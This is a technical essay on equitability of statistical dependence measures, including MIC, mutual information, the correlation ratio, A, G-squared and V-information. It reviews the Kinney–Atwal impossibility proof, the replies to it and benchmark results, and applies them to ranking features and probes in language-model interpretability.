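Researchers rarely score a single feature. They score hundreds or thousands of candidates and then look closely at the few with the highest scores, so the scores have to be comparable between features that affect the output in differently shaped ways. Kinney and Atwal (2014), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, give a simple case in which ordinary R-squared fails this requirement. The output is

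Y = Z² + ½ + η,

where the noise η is uniform between −½ and ½. If Z is uniform between 0 and 1, the curve only rises, and the best straight line explains 48% of the variance. If Z is uniform between −1 and 1, the curve falls and then rises, and the best line explains nothing. Yet Z² has the same distribution in both cases and so does the noise. The correlation ratio is 0.52 both times, and the mutual information is 0.72 bits, or 0.5 nats. In a ranking by linear R-squared, a feature with a faint linear effect would come above the feature with the symmetrical curve.

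Testing each feature for statistical significance leaves too many features. *Equitability, Interval Estimation, and Statistical Power* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2020) mentions a gene-expression dataset in which several measures found significant relationships in 65 to 75% of all pairs of variables. Text features probably have the same problem, since most properties of a text correlate at least weakly with many others. So researchers have to rank features by the strength of the relationship. But a measure of dependence is guaranteed only to be zero when two variables are independent and above zero otherwise. The size of a non-zero score may depend heavily on the shape of the relationship.

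### The maximal information coefficient

The word "equitability" comes from a 2011 article in *Science* by Reshef and colleagues. They called a measure equitable if it gives "similar scores to equally noisy relationships of different types". *Equitability Analysis of the Maximal Information Coefficient, with Comparisons* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2013) kept this definition and tested it under several models of noise. Neither paper defined equitability formally.

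The 2011 article also introduced a score that was supposed to have the property, the maximal information coefficient or MIC. To compute it, draw a grid over the scatterplot of Z and Y, with columns and rows of any widths. Count the share of points in each cell and calculate the mutual information between column and row. This can't exceed the logarithm of the number of columns or of the number of rows, whichever is smaller, so dividing by that logarithm gives a number between 0 and 1. MIC is the largest such number over all permitted grids:

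MIC = max [ I(column; row) / log₂ min(number of columns, number of rows) ].

The grids need a size limit because giving every value of Y its own row and splitting the points evenly between two columns would otherwise produce a score of 1 for any data. Reshef and colleagues allowed at most n^0.6 cells for n observations, or about 63 cells for 1,000 prompts. Kinney and Atwal note that this exponent had no mathematical rationale. Even with the limit, there are too many grids to try, so the software approximates the maximum.

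MIC can be 1 for a noisy relationship. Suppose half of the points lie in the lower left quarter of the plot and half in the upper right. A two-by-two grid then gives a mutual information of 1 bit. Dividing this by log₂ 2 = 1 gives an MIC of 1, however the points are scattered inside each quarter. Adding noise within the quarters lowers the mutual information of Z and Y but leaves MIC at 1.

Reshef and colleagues claimed that MIC was equitable and that mutual information was not. They supported both claims with simulations and gave no proof.

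### Why no score can satisfy the formal definition

Kinney and Atwal turned the informal definition into an equation. Suppose that Y = f(Z) + η, and let R²[f(Z); Y] be the squared correlation between the output and the noiseless value f(Z). A measure D is R²-equitable if

D[Z; Y] = g(R²[f(Z); Y])

for every such relationship, with the same function g each time. Someone who knew D could then infer how noisy the relationship was without knowing f. The noise may have any distribution, and it may depend on Z, but only through f(Z).

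They then proved that only a useless measure can meet this condition. The proof is short:

1. Take Y = Z + η. Here f(Z) is Z itself, so the score has to be g(R²[Z; Y]).
2. Choose any invertible function h, meaning one that never gives the same value for two different inputs. Define μ = Y − h(Z), so that Y = h(Z) + μ. The data are exactly the same as before.
3. Check that μ counts as noise. It may depend on Z only through h(Z). But h(Z) determines Z, so any dependence on Z is also a dependence on h(Z), and the condition holds automatically.
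4. The score therefore also has to be g(R²[h(Z); Y]).
5. R²[h(Z); Y] changes with the choice of h, while D[Z; Y] can't change, because the joint distribution of Z and Y is the same throughout. So g must give the same value for different levels of R-squared.
6. It follows that g is constant, and D has the same value for all data.

As an example of step 5, suppose Z and η are both standard normal. Then R²[Z; Y] is 0.5, and R²[h(Z); Y] is 0.3 when h(Z) = Z³. For a score to be R²-equitable, g(0.5) would therefore have to equal g(0.3). In the same way, with a less noisy relationship and other functions h, g would have to be equal at practically any two values between 0 and 1.

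A simpler argument rules out MIC in particular. Replacing Y by an increasing function of Y changes R-squared but leaves MIC unchanged, because the grid lines can move along with the points.

### Self-equitability

Since R-squared could not serve as the yardstick for noise, Kinney and Atwal proposed using the measure itself. A measure is self-equitable if it is symmetric and

D[Z; Y] = D[f(Z); Y]

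whenever Y depends on Z only through f(Z). In the opening example, Y depends on Z only through Z². A self-equitable score for Z and Y therefore equals the score for Z² and Y, whether Z runs from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1.

This condition follows from a basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality. Suppose that Z influences Y only through some intermediate variable V. The inequality then requires

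D[Z; Y] ≤ D[V; Y].

Kinney and Atwal compare the data processing inequality to the children's game of telephone, in which the third child's words should depend more on the second child's than on the first's. Self-equitability follows from applying the inequality twice. If Y depends on Z only through f(Z), then f(Z) is the intermediate variable, and D[Z; Y] ≤ D[f(Z); Y]. But f(Z) is also computed from Z and has no other connection to Y, so Z is an intermediate variable between f(Z) and Y. This gives D[f(Z); Y] ≤ D[Z; Y], so the two scores must be equal.

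Mutual information satisfies the data processing inequality because there are two ways to split up the information that Z and V together carry about Y:

I(V; Y) + I(Z; Y | V) = I(Z; Y) + I(V; Y | Z).

When Z influences Y only through V, the term I(Z; Y | V) is zero, since Z adds no information about Y once V is known. The term I(V; Y | Z) can't be negative, so I(Z; Y) ≤ I(V; Y).

MIC breaks both rules. A self-equitable measure must stay the same under any invertible relabelling of either variable, including one that shuffles the order of the values. The columns and rows of a MIC grid are unbroken intervals, so shuffling can scatter points that previously fit into one cell. Kinney and Atwal give three relationships that differ only by such shuffles. Each has 1.5 bits of mutual information, but their MIC values are 1.0, 0.95 and 0.75. In another of their examples, four variables form a chain.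 The two inner variables share 1.5 bits and have a MIC of 0.95. The two outer variables, connected only through the inner ones, share 1 bit but have a MIC of 1.0.

But self-equitability is a weak requirement. A score that is always 7 satisfies it, and so does minus the mutual information, as Kinney and Atwal point out. They therefore recommend the data processing inequality as the stricter test. Even then, "equally noisy" only means "equal according to D", which doesn't tell a reader how much variance a feature predicts. In the toy network, mutual information ranks W above Z, even though Z predicts more of the variance.

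Only the symmetry requirement excludes the correlation ratio from the published definition of self-equitability. Kinney and Atwal's 2013 preprint of the same title defined self-equitability by the equation alone, and the correlation ratio satisfies that equation. If Y depends on Z only through f(Z), then E[Y|Z] = E[Y|f(Z)], so the ratio is the same for Z and f(Z). The ratio is not symmetric because the share of Y's variance that Z predicts can differ from the share of Z's variance that Y predicts. Someone who only wants to explain an output by a feature loses little by dropping symmetry.

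### A trend hidden in the noise

Murrell and colleagues replied to the impossibility proof in a letter to the same journal, objecting that its definition of noise was loose enough to include a trend. In the numerical example above, the noise that goes with h(Z) = Z³ is μ = Z − Z³ + η, which averages −6 at Z = 2 and +6 at Z = −2. Most people would call that a systematic relationship between Z and Y that h describes incorrectly.

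Reshef and colleagues give an even plainer case in their 2020 paper. Let Y = Z² exactly, with Z between 0 and 1. The proof's definition also allows us to write Y = Z + η, where the "noise" η = Z² − Z is completely determined by Z. If Z is uniformly distributed, R-squared is 1 under the first description and 0.94 under the second.

In *Reply to Murrell et al* (2014), Kinney and Atwal answered that whether a measure is equitable depends strongly on which noise terms the definition allows, and that a narrower definition of noise makes the criterion weaker. This is true, but it also limits their own theorem, which they proved for one very large class of relationships. As Reshef and colleagues observe, the proof doesn't carry over to the smaller classes they had simulated, and it concerns only perfect equitability. The 2011 simulations used uniform noise of constant width, which can't hide a trend.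 Later papers have sometimes cited the theorem without its conditions. For example, *An improved algorithm for the maximal information coefficient and its application* (2021) contains the unqualified sentence "Perfect equitability does not exist".

### Noise that averages zero at every value of the feature

The obvious repair is to require that the noise have mean zero at every value of Z. Then

E[Y|Z] = f(Z) + E[η|Z] = f(Z),

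so the joint distribution of Z and Y determines f, and step 2 of the proof no longer works. Of all the descriptions of the example with normal variables, only Y = Z + η survives.

The rest takes one line. Noise with mean zero at every Z is uncorrelated with f(Z), so Cov(f(Z), Y) = Var(f(Z)), and

R²[f(Z); Y] = Var(f(Z))² / (Var(f(Z)) · Var(Y)) = Var(E[Y|Z]) / Var(Y).

This is the correlation ratio. It equals R² for every shape of f, so g is the identity. Perfect R²-equitability is therefore possible under an assumption that most statisticians would make anyway.

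The repair does not work for mutual information, A, MIC or Chatterjee's coefficient. All four stay the same when an increasing function rescales the output, but R-squared changes. In the earlier example with four prompts, it was 0.80 for logit differences and 0.46 for probabilities. The noise, measured from each group's average, has mean zero on both scales, so a score that is equal on the two scales would again need g(0.80) = g(0.46). A researcher has to choose between a score that doesn't depend on the scale of Y and one that tracks the share of variance on a particular scale.

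### A feature that changes only the spread

The correlation ratio is not a measure of dependence, since it can be 0 when Y depends on Z, as in the case Y = ZW. For a more realistic example, imagine a model that reads film reviews, with

Y = logit("good") − logit("bad").

Half of the reviews are positive (S = 1) and half negative (S = −1). Independently of this, half of them contain an intensifier such as "extremely" (Z = 1) and half do not (Z = 0). The intensifier triples the strength of the verdict:

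Y = S·(1 + 2Z).

Without an intensifier, Y is 1 or −1, and with one it is 3 or −3. The average is 0 either way. The variance is 1 without an intensifier and 9 with one, which averages to 5, the same as the total variance. The intensifier's correlation ratio is therefore 1 − 5/5 = 0. Sentiment explains 80% of the variance, and the remaining 20% comes from the interaction between sentiment and intensifier.

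Yet the intensifier matters for every review. Adding one to a positive review raises Y by 2, and adding one to a negative review lowers Y by 2. The effects cancel in the average. The other measures are all above zero, but they disagree wildly about how strong the relationship is:

| Measure | Value for the intensifier |
|---|---|
| Correlation ratio | 0 |
| Chatterjee's coefficient, predicting Y from Z | 0.20 |
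| G²(Y\|Z) | 0.40 |
| A (large-sample limit) | 0.75 |
| MIC (large-sample limit) | 1.00 |

MIC is 1 because the size of Y shows whether the review contains an intensifier. A grid with two columns and separate rows for −3, the middle values and 3 captures that full bit of information. For the same reason, A is 0.75, its maximum for a feature that divides the prompts evenly.

None of these values is wrong, and equitability doesn't determine which is best. In Kinney and Atwal's framework, the noise can depend on Z only through f(Z). When f is flat, f(Z) is constant, so the noise can't depend on Z at all. The intensifier's noise does depend on Z, so it is outside the class of noisy functions to which R²-equitability applies.

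A second calculation, the correlation ratio between Z and the squared residuals (Y − E[Y|Z])², catches such features. For the intensifier, Z determines whether the squared residual is 1 or 9, so the ratio is 1. For the product Y = ZW of two independent standard normal features, it is 0.25.

### Equitability over a stated set of relationships

Reshef and colleagues reject the correlation ratio as a general solution for much the same reason. R-squared around a flexible regression curve would be 0 for points on a circle, a relationship that someone exploring data would want to find. They want a true measure of dependence whose values also give at least approximate information about R-squared. Their 2020 definition therefore describes how equitable a measure is, and for which relationships, rather than simply whether it is equitable.

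The user first states a set of relationships, including the functions, the distribution of Z and the noise, and a notion of strength, such as R-squared. The calculation then has three steps:

1. For each level of R-squared, find the range in which the score usually falls, for every relationship in the set with that R-squared. Join these ranges into one interval.
2. For a given score, collect all the levels of R-squared whose intervals contain it. The smallest interval covering them is the interval estimate of R-squared for that score.
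3. Find the widest such estimate over all possible scores. If its width is d, the measure is "1/d-equitable" on that set.

A measure with d = 0 is perfectly equitable. With unlimited data, mutual information has d = 0 if the set contains only pairs of jointly normal variables, because it is then a fixed function of the squared correlation.

The opening example illustrates the definition when sampling error is negligible. Let the set contain the symmetrical parabola, Z² with Z uniform between −1 and 1, and a straight line with Z uniform between 0 and 1, each with uniform noise of any width. The squared linear correlation is 0 for the parabola whatever the noise, so a score of 0 is compatible with almost any R-squared, and d is 1, the worst possible value. A does far better. When the noise is 1 unit wide, both relationships have 0.5 nats of mutual information, so A is 0.63 for both. R-squared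 is 0.50 for the line and 0.516 for the parabola, so the interval at that score is only 0.016 wide, although intervals at other scores may be wider.

Adding a straight line with a normally distributed feature and normal noise to the set makes the interval at a score of 0.63 about eight times as wide. A equals R-squared for this relationship, so an A of 0.63 means an R-squared of 0.63, and the interval now runs from 0.50 to 0.63. The functions are the same as before, and only the distributions of the feature and the noise are new. Kinney and Atwal were right that whether a measure is equitable depends on the allowed noise, and calling a measure equitable means little without specifying the set of relationships.

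The width also determines how well a score can rank features. Reshef and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, d is at most a given value if and only if tests based on the score can reliably distinguish weaker relationships from stronger ones whenever their strengths differ by more than that value. An ordinary test of independence only has to distinguish zero strength from any other strength. For a researcher with thousands of features at an R-squared of 0.3 and a handful at 0.8, separating the two groups matters more than detecting that a relationship exists.

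Ding and Li proposed another notion of strength, called robust equitability. Suppose that, after both variables are replaced by their ranks, a share p of the points lies on some curve and the rest are scattered as if the variables were independent. A robust-equitable score depends only on p, not on the shape of the curve. One such score is the largest difference, over all regions, between a region's probability under the actual distribution of ranks and its probability under independence. The curve itself gives this largest difference, because it has probability p under the actual distribution and zero under independence. In the earlier example, where a feature fixes the output on only 1% of prompts and the true value of A is 1, this score is 0.01.

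This kind of noise is more like a switch than a measurement error. It could be a suitable model for a feature that a network uses only in certain contexts, as long as the feature is irrelevant in all the others.

### What counts as noise inside a network

Reshef and colleagues acknowledge that we seldom have a neat description of the noise in real data, and they want a measure to be equitable under as many noise models as possible. We know more about the noise in a network, because the noise in any relationship between Z and Y consists entirely of other features.

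The assumption that the noise has mean zero at each value of Z is the easiest to defend, because choosing f(Z) = E[Y|Z] makes it true by construction. The correlation ratio is therefore R²-equitable for any network, prompt set and feature, as long as "signal" means the average output at each value of Z.

Most simulations also assume that the noise is independent of Z, which may not be true of a real network. The assumption holds if the output is a sum, f(Z) + g(W), and the features are independent, as in the toy network. It fails with the intensifier, because the other feature's contribution triples when Z is 1. Interactions like this are probably common in language models, because most of them divide the activations by a measure of their overall size shortly before computing the logits. A feature that makes the activations larger therefore weakens the effect of every other feature on the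 output. Kinney and Atwal's looser condition, that the noise depend on Z only through f(Z), can also fail, because two values of a feature may give the same average output but very different spreads.

The shape of the noise also matters, at least for measures based on mutual information. If many small, independent features make up the rest of the output, their sum will be roughly normal. If one or two large yes-or-no features dominate it, the residuals will form clumps. Clumped noise has low entropy for its variance, which raises A without changing the correlation ratio. Researchers should check for clumps by plotting a histogram of the residuals before comparing values of A between features.

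Z can also contain errors. A property computed exactly from the text, such as its length, has none, but people or other models often supply the labels, and they make mistakes. These mistakes make even the correlation ratio less equitable, because they lower it more for curved relationships than for straight ones. Suppose that the true feature and the recorded one are jointly normal with a squared correlation of 0.8. A linear effect then keeps 80% of its share of the variance, but a purely quadratic one keeps only 0.8², or 64%. In the toy network, Z's share would fall from 0.60 to 0.38 and W's from 0.40 to 0.32. With a squared correlation of 0.6, the shares would be 0.22 and 0.24, so W would rank above Z.

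Correlated features cause a deeper problem, and they can do so while every assumption about noise holds. Suppose that the network computes Y = W and ignores Z, but that Z and W are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.6 in the prompt set. Then

Y = 0.6·Z + η,

where η is normal, has mean zero and is independent of Z. This is the textbook model of a noisy straight line, and the correlation ratio is 0.36. A is 0.36 as well. As a statement about prediction that is correct.

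If a researcher takes f to mean how the output responds when Z alone changes, f is flat. The noise is then W, which averages 0.6·Z at each value of Z, so it contains the kind of trend Murrell and colleagues objected to. Under this causal reading, another feature really does produce the trend, so it isn't an artefact of how f is defined. The joint distribution of Z and Y would be the same if the network computed 0.6·Z and added independent noise from elsewhere, so any score calculated from Z and Y alone has the same value in both cases.

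## How the measures perform on simulated data

Most of the values given so far are limits that the scores approach as the number of prompts grows. With a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, the estimates can be far from those limits, and the error may depend on the shape of the relationship. Researchers study these errors with simulations in which they set the true strength themselves. They choose a function f, draw values of Z and add noise to f(Z). If the noise is independent of Z, a noise variance of

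Var(f(Z))·(1/R² − 1)

produces whatever R-squared they want. An R-squared of 0.2, for example, needs noise with four times the variance of f(Z). They then compute a score on many samples and check whether it depends only on R-squared or also on f.

### A rerun that reversed the verdict on mutual information

The 2011 article that introduced MIC, the grid-based score, relied on simulations of this kind. Its noisy samples had 250 to 1,000 points, depending on the function. At the same R-squared, estimates of mutual information differed strongly between functions, while MIC varied without a clear pattern. But when Kinney and Atwal repeated the analysis with 5,000 points and a different estimator setting, mutual information followed R-squared closely. MIC depended strongly on how close the function was to always rising or always falling, at least when R-squared was below about 0.5.

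Both studies used an estimator by Kraskov and colleagues, which in effect averages the density of the data over each point's k nearest neighbours. This works if the density hardly changes over that distance. The 2011 article used the default setting, k = 6, and Kinney and Atwal used k = 1. On a low-noise sine wave with a few hundred points, the six nearest neighbours can stretch along a bend in the curve, so the estimator averages in the empty space beside the curve and underestimates the information. The error is smaller for a straight line, so the two shapes get different scores.

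The original article also compared noiseless relationships, using 320 points for each. Its estimates of mutual information differed between functions. These differences came entirely from the estimator because, as Kinney and Atwal point out, the true value is infinite for every noiseless relationship between continuous variables. The article had wrongly attributed them to mutual information itself. Small samples had also made MIC look better, because its random scatter was large enough to hide its dependence on shape.

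### Where the noise is and how many points there are

Reshef and colleagues, who introduced MIC, answered with larger tests. In their 2013 paper, they found MIC more equitable than mutual information under almost all of six noise models, and under all six when there were fewer than 5,000 points. Reshef, Reshef and colleagues made the largest comparison in *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence* (2015). They used 16 to 21 functions, four ways of spacing the points, and normal noise in the output, in the recorded feature or in both. They drew 500 samples for every function at each of 41 levels of R-squared. They also replaced the original MIC with MICe, a faster estimator of the same quantity.

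One of these cases, from the 2020 paper by Reshef and colleagues that defines equitability formally, has 500 points equally spaced along the curve and noise in both variables. The equitability was 2.92 for MICe, 1.04 for mutual information and 1 for distance correlation, which is based on the distances between pairs of points. Equitability is 1 divided by the width of the widest interval of R-squared values compatible with a single score, so the widths are 0.34, 0.96 and 1. In the worst case, a MICe score might leave open any R-squared from 0.30 to 0.64, while a mutual information score leaves open almost the whole range from 0 to 1 and a distance correlation score leaves open all of it.

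The 2015 study gives these widths for all the settings. It rescales mutual information, I, to 1 − exp(−2I), the large-sample limit of A, so its results also show how well a different estimator of that limit performs. The table covers the cases with points equally spaced along the curve. Smaller numbers are better.

| Points | Noise in | MICe | Mutual information, k = 1 | Mutual information, larger k | Distance correlation |
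|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Output | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | Output | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 500 | Both variables | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | Output | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 5,000 | Both variables | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.98 |

The best k depends on the number of points. Averaging over more neighbours makes the estimate steadier but blurs the curve more. With 500 points and noise in the output, the blurring matters more, so k = 1 is better. With 5,000 points the neighbours are close together, and the larger k is much better. With k = 1, which Kinney and Atwal chose, mutual information did no better than MICe in this test, even with 5,000 points. This doesn't contradict their result, because they were looking for a systematic dependence on shape, while the widths also include random scatter.

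MICe was the most equitable measure in 32 of the 36 combinations of sample size, spacing and noise. Mutual information was the most equitable in the other four, the four with 5,000 points and noise only in the output. These four matter most for interpretability because they cover every feature without labelling errors, including any that a researcher reads off the activations. For features that people label, the results with noise in both variables are a better guide.

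In the rows where the recorded feature is noisy, the benchmark defines R-squared as the squared correlation between Y and f of the recorded value. But f may no longer be the best predictor of Y from the recorded value, so this R-squared can be lower than the correlation ratio. A score that estimated the correlation ratio perfectly would therefore look somewhat inequitable.

Reshef and colleagues also dropped five very steep functions in simulations where the feature was noisy or the points were spread along the range of Z, because every method did badly on them. One of these functions stays at 0 for the lower 49% of the range and climbs to 1 within the next 2%. A feature that affects the output only above some threshold would have the same shape. Real prompts are not spaced along the curve, which isn't known in advance, so the published widths are probably too narrow for such features.

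### A on one feature and on two

Murrell and colleagues tested A, their likelihood-based measure, on 16 functions with 1,000 points each and normal noise. Its estimates were roughly equitable and closer to R-squared than MIC was, especially for weak relationships. They warn that other kinds of noise could give different results. They left comparing A with other estimators of mutual information for later work, so it is unclear whether their kernel method does better than the nearest-neighbour method in the table above.

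On a noiseless circle, where both scores should approach 1, A needed far fewer points than MIC to get close. A scored above 0.99 with 200 points or more, whereas MIC reached only about 0.74 with 10,000.

MIC also converges slowly to 0 when the variables are unrelated. *An improved algorithm for the maximal information coefficient and its application* reports simulations in which the average score for independent variables was 0.18 with 250 points, 0.11 with 1,000 and 0.02 with 20,000. This happens because MIC searches for the best grid, and some grid will always fit the chance pattern in a sample. If a researcher scored one feature on 250 prompts and another on 20,000, MIC would favour the first just because its sample was smaller. A modified algorithm, which stops dividing the grid when a significance test finds no further structure, reduced the average at 250 points to 0.06. It also made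 the score much less sensitive to the limit on the number of cells.

Murrell and colleagues then added noise to 16 functions of two variables and drew 4,000 points from each. A was again very close to R-squared. They give no figures for how far A falls short of R-squared with more variables, so nobody can use their results to correct a high-dimensional estimate.

A can be calculated for two features at once, which helps when features are correlated. In one simulation, W is uniform between −1 and 1, and Z and Y are both W² plus separate noise. Z predicts Y well, but adds nothing once W is known. To measure what Z adds, Murrell and colleagues subtracted the value of A for W alone from its value for Z and W together. They got 0, the correct answer. The same subtraction with linear R-squared gave 0.90, because a straight line in W explains none of the variance in Y, so there was nothing to subtract.

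In a second simulation, Y was Z plus noise, so Z did add something. The linear method again gave 0.90 and the new one gave 0.28. A linear analysis also gives 0.28 if it controls for W² instead of W. For a researcher with two correlated text features, the new method improves on a single score, but only if she has identified and measured W.

### G-squared

Wang and colleagues compared G-squared, which fits separate straight lines to pieces of the data, with ten other methods. They used the functions from Reshef and colleagues' 2015 study, with 225 points per sample and 1,000 samples for each setting. For every pair of relationship strengths, they measured how often a test based on each score distinguished the stronger relationship from the weaker one. Averaged over all pairs, the rate was 60% for both estimators of G-squared and for MICe, and lower for all the other methods, including mutual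 information.

This tie is good evidence for G-squared because the functions came from a rival. But the criterion was easier to meet than the one in the 2015 study. Wang and colleagues averaged over functions, so a method could fail badly on one shape and still score well if it did well on the others. The interval widths in the table above depend instead on the worst combination of shapes.

In a smaller test, they also let the noise shrink as the feature grew, for both a straight line and a quadratic curve. G-squared still gave similar scores to relationships with the same R-squared, and MICe did slightly worse. Interactions between features in a network can make the noise vary with Z in this way, but most other benchmarks leave this out.

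### The dispute over power

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a relationship that exists, usually with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%. *Comment on "Detecting Novel Associations In Large Data Sets"* (Simon and Tibshirani, 2014) compares the power of MIC, Pearson's correlation and distance correlation on eight relationships at increasing levels of noise. MIC had less power than distance correlation on all of them except a high-frequency sine wave. On the straight line, it also had less power than Pearson's correlation. Malka Gorfine and two colleagues found in their own simulations that MIC had "extremely low power" on certain datasets, according to a comment quoted in *further thoughts on nonparametric correlation measures* (2012).

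Simon and Tibshirani concluded that MIC would produce too many false positives in large searches, and that equitability "is not very useful, if it has low power". Low power increases the share of findings that are false, even though the rate of false alarms stays at 5%. If 100 of 1,000 features are related to the output, the other 900 produce about 45 false alarms. A test with 80% power also finds 80 real relationships, so 36% of its findings are false. With 20% power, it finds only 20 real relationships, and the false share rises to 69%.

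MIC's developers replied that its main contribution was equitability, even if that meant lower power, according to *The Generalized Mean Information Coefficient* (2013). Their 2015 study added that the critics had used the wrong setting. The default limit on the grid, about 42 cells for 500 points, had been chosen for equitability. For detecting relationships, they found that about 4 to 12 cells work best, and lowering the limit improved MIC's power a good deal. A coarse grid has fewer chances to fit random patterns, but it can't distinguish a strong relationship from a slightly stronger one.

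They also proposed a separate score for detection, TICe, which adds up the values from all the grids instead of taking the largest. In *Measuring dependence powerfully and equitably* (2015), TICe had more power than distance correlation on five of Simon and Tibshirani's eight relationships and about the same on the other three. So the critics were right about MIC as people were using it, and MIC's developers largely accept in their reply that one setting can't serve both purposes.

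G-squared did well when Wang and colleagues tested its power on eight functions, again with 225 points. It had more power than the other methods on shapes that suit piecewise lines, such as a triangle wave, and slightly less than Pearson's correlation and distance correlation on the straight line. Murrell and colleagues found that A had more power than MIC on six of seven relationships, but they ran MIC with its default setting.

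The choice of functions can change how a method ranks in such comparisons. In the 2015 study, Reshef and colleagues ranked twelve methods by the R-squared that each needed for 50% power, averaged over the eight relationships. Distance correlation came tenth, but it came third when they left out the high-frequency sine wave and the circle.

Power is a minor concern for most work on language models, because it is easy to collect many prompts. With 5,000 independent prompts, a linear R-squared of only 0.01 is about seven standard errors from zero, so nearly every feature with some connection to the output will pass a significance test. Power matters more for small, hand-written prompt sets. With 225 prompts, the same relationship is about 1.5 standard errors from zero, and a test would usually miss it.

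### Who designed the benchmarks

| Benchmark | Measure its designers proposed or defended | Points per sample | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshef and colleagues, 2015, equitability | MIC | 250 to 5,000 | MICe in 32 of 36 settings |
| Kinney and Atwal, equitability | Mutual information | 5,000 | Mutual information |
| Murrell and colleagues, equitability | A | 1,000 | A |
| Wang and colleagues, equitability | G-squared | 225 | G-squared and MICe, tied |

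In each of these benchmarks, the designers' favoured measure ranked first or tied for first. This could happen without cheating, because people who invent a measure know how to tune it and tend to test it on the kind of data they designed it for. Still, results that went against the designers' interests deserve more weight. The strongest are the finding by MIC's designers that mutual information was more equitable in four settings, and Murrell and colleagues' finding that A falls too low with many variables. Simon and Tibshirani were not testing a measure of their own, since Székely and Rizzo developed distance correlation, but they tested power, not equitability.

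None of these benchmarks includes the rank-based estimate of the correlation ratio, estimators of mutual information that train a neural network, or Chatterjee's coefficient, which dates from 2019. They therefore can't settle whether A or G-squared is better than a direct estimate of the share of variance. They do show that a measure with good properties in the limit of unlimited data is of little use if its estimator needs more data than the researcher has. One example is maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any transformations of the two variables can achieve. Its square can never be lower than R-squared, but in the 2015 study the standard algorithm often estimated it to be lower.

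### From simulated points to activations

The simulations quite closely resemble a common interpretability task with one feature and one output. A researcher reduces the activations to a single number, such as the weighted sum w·H that a linear probe computes, and asks how strongly it predicts a logit difference. With several thousand independent prompts, this task is within the range the benchmarks cover. However, the benchmarks used normal or uniform noise, whereas the noise in a network comes from its other features and may form clumps. A researcher can check whether this affects the score by keeping the recorded values of Z, choosing a few plausible functions, and adding residuals from the real data at known strengths. If the score varies widely at the same R-squared, it is unsuitable for ranking features in that dataset.

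Speed also matters when there are many features. In the 2015 tests on 5,000 points, the nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information took 0.04 seconds, the original MIC took 19 seconds, and MICe took between 0.02 and 0.34 seconds, depending on its settings. At those speeds, scoring 10,000 features on a single machine would take about seven minutes with the nearest-neighbour estimate and more than two days with the original MIC.

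The benchmarks stop at two features, apart from Murrell and colleagues' remark that A gets worse with more, whereas a whole activation vector usually has hundreds or thousands of entries. Methods based on neighbours or kernels need other prompts close to each prompt, which become scarcer as the number of entries grows. Suppose that every entry is spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and that "close" means within a window 0.1 wide in each entry. Out of 5,000 prompts, on average about 500 are close to a typical prompt with one entry, 50 with two, 5 with three and fewer than one with four.

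Real activations are not spread so evenly, and if they lie near a low-dimensional surface, the problem may be milder than this calculation implies. But none of the benchmarks covers that case, so the accuracy of an estimate of A for the full vector would be untested.

Reducing the vector to one number avoids the problem only if the researcher fixes w before computing the score. In the simulations, both variables were given in advance. If the researcher tries many directions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. She can prevent this by choosing w on one set of prompts and computing the score on another.

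## What a linear probe score measures

A linear probe also reduces the activations to one number, w·H, but the fitting procedure chooses the weights w so that this number predicts a concept label. Neither training nor scoring the probe uses the output Y. In the toy network, H = (Z, W, D) and D is a copy of Z, so the weights (1, 0, 0) recover Z exactly and the probe's R-squared is 1. The weights (0, 0, 1) do equally well, although the formula for Y doesn't contain D. If we replaced that formula with Y = W, which doesn't contain Z, the probe would still score 1.

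A linear regression from H to Y gives a very different R-squared, 0.4. Z and D are uncorrelated with Y, so the best weights are (0, √0.4, 0) and all of the R-squared comes from W. A researcher who relied only on linear fits would find that the network represents Z perfectly, but would wrongly conclude that the output doesn't depend on it.

| Prediction in the toy network | Functions allowed | R-squared |
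|---|---|---|
| Z from H (the probe) | Linear | 1 |
| Y from H | Linear | 0.4 |
| Y from Z | Linear | 0 |
| Y from Z | Any | 0.6 |
| Y from H | Any | 1 |

### V-information

The rows of this table differ in the target, the input and the functions allowed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that makes all of these choices explicit. Let T be the target, X the input and V a family of predictors. Each predictor f turns an input x into a probability distribution f[x] over the values of T, and it has one more distribution, f[∅], for use when there is no input. Two losses follow:

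L(T) = the lowest average of −log f[∅](T) for any f in V,

L(T|X) = the lowest average of −log f[X](T) for any f in V.

The V-information is the amount by which seeing the input lowers the loss:

I_V(X→T) = L(T) − L(T|X).

The family must include predictors that ignore their input. This ensures that V-information is never negative and is zero when X and T are independent.

Some familiar measures are special cases of V-information. Suppose every predictor outputs a normal distribution with variance fixed at ½. The loss is then the squared error plus a constant, so the V-information is Var(T) minus the lowest mean squared error in the family.

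- If the predicted mean has to be a linear function of X, this is R-squared times Var(T), as Xu and colleagues prove.
- If the mean can be any function of X, the best choice is E[T|X], and the result is the correlation ratio times Var(T).
- If V contains all distributions, normal or not, the V-information is the mutual information I, and 1 − exp(−2I) is the large-sample limit of A.

Mutual information is in nats, while the fixed-variance results are in squared units of T. We can put them on one scale by letting the predictors choose the variance too. With one variance for all inputs, the lowest loss is ½·log(2πe·s), where s is the mean squared error. Therefore

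I_V = ½·log(Var(T)/s), and 1 − exp(−2·I_V) = 1 − s/Var(T),

which is R-squared. If the variance may also change with the input, the same transformation gives G-squared.

| Family V | 1 − exp(−2·I_V) | Y from Z | Y from W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, linear mean, one variance | Linear R-squared | 0 | 0.4 |
| Normal, any mean, one variance | Correlation ratio | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Normal, any mean, any variance | G²(Y\|X) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
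| All distributions | A | Below 0.6 | At least 0.78 |

The values for Z show that a larger family doesn't always give a higher value, because it also improves the prediction made without the input.

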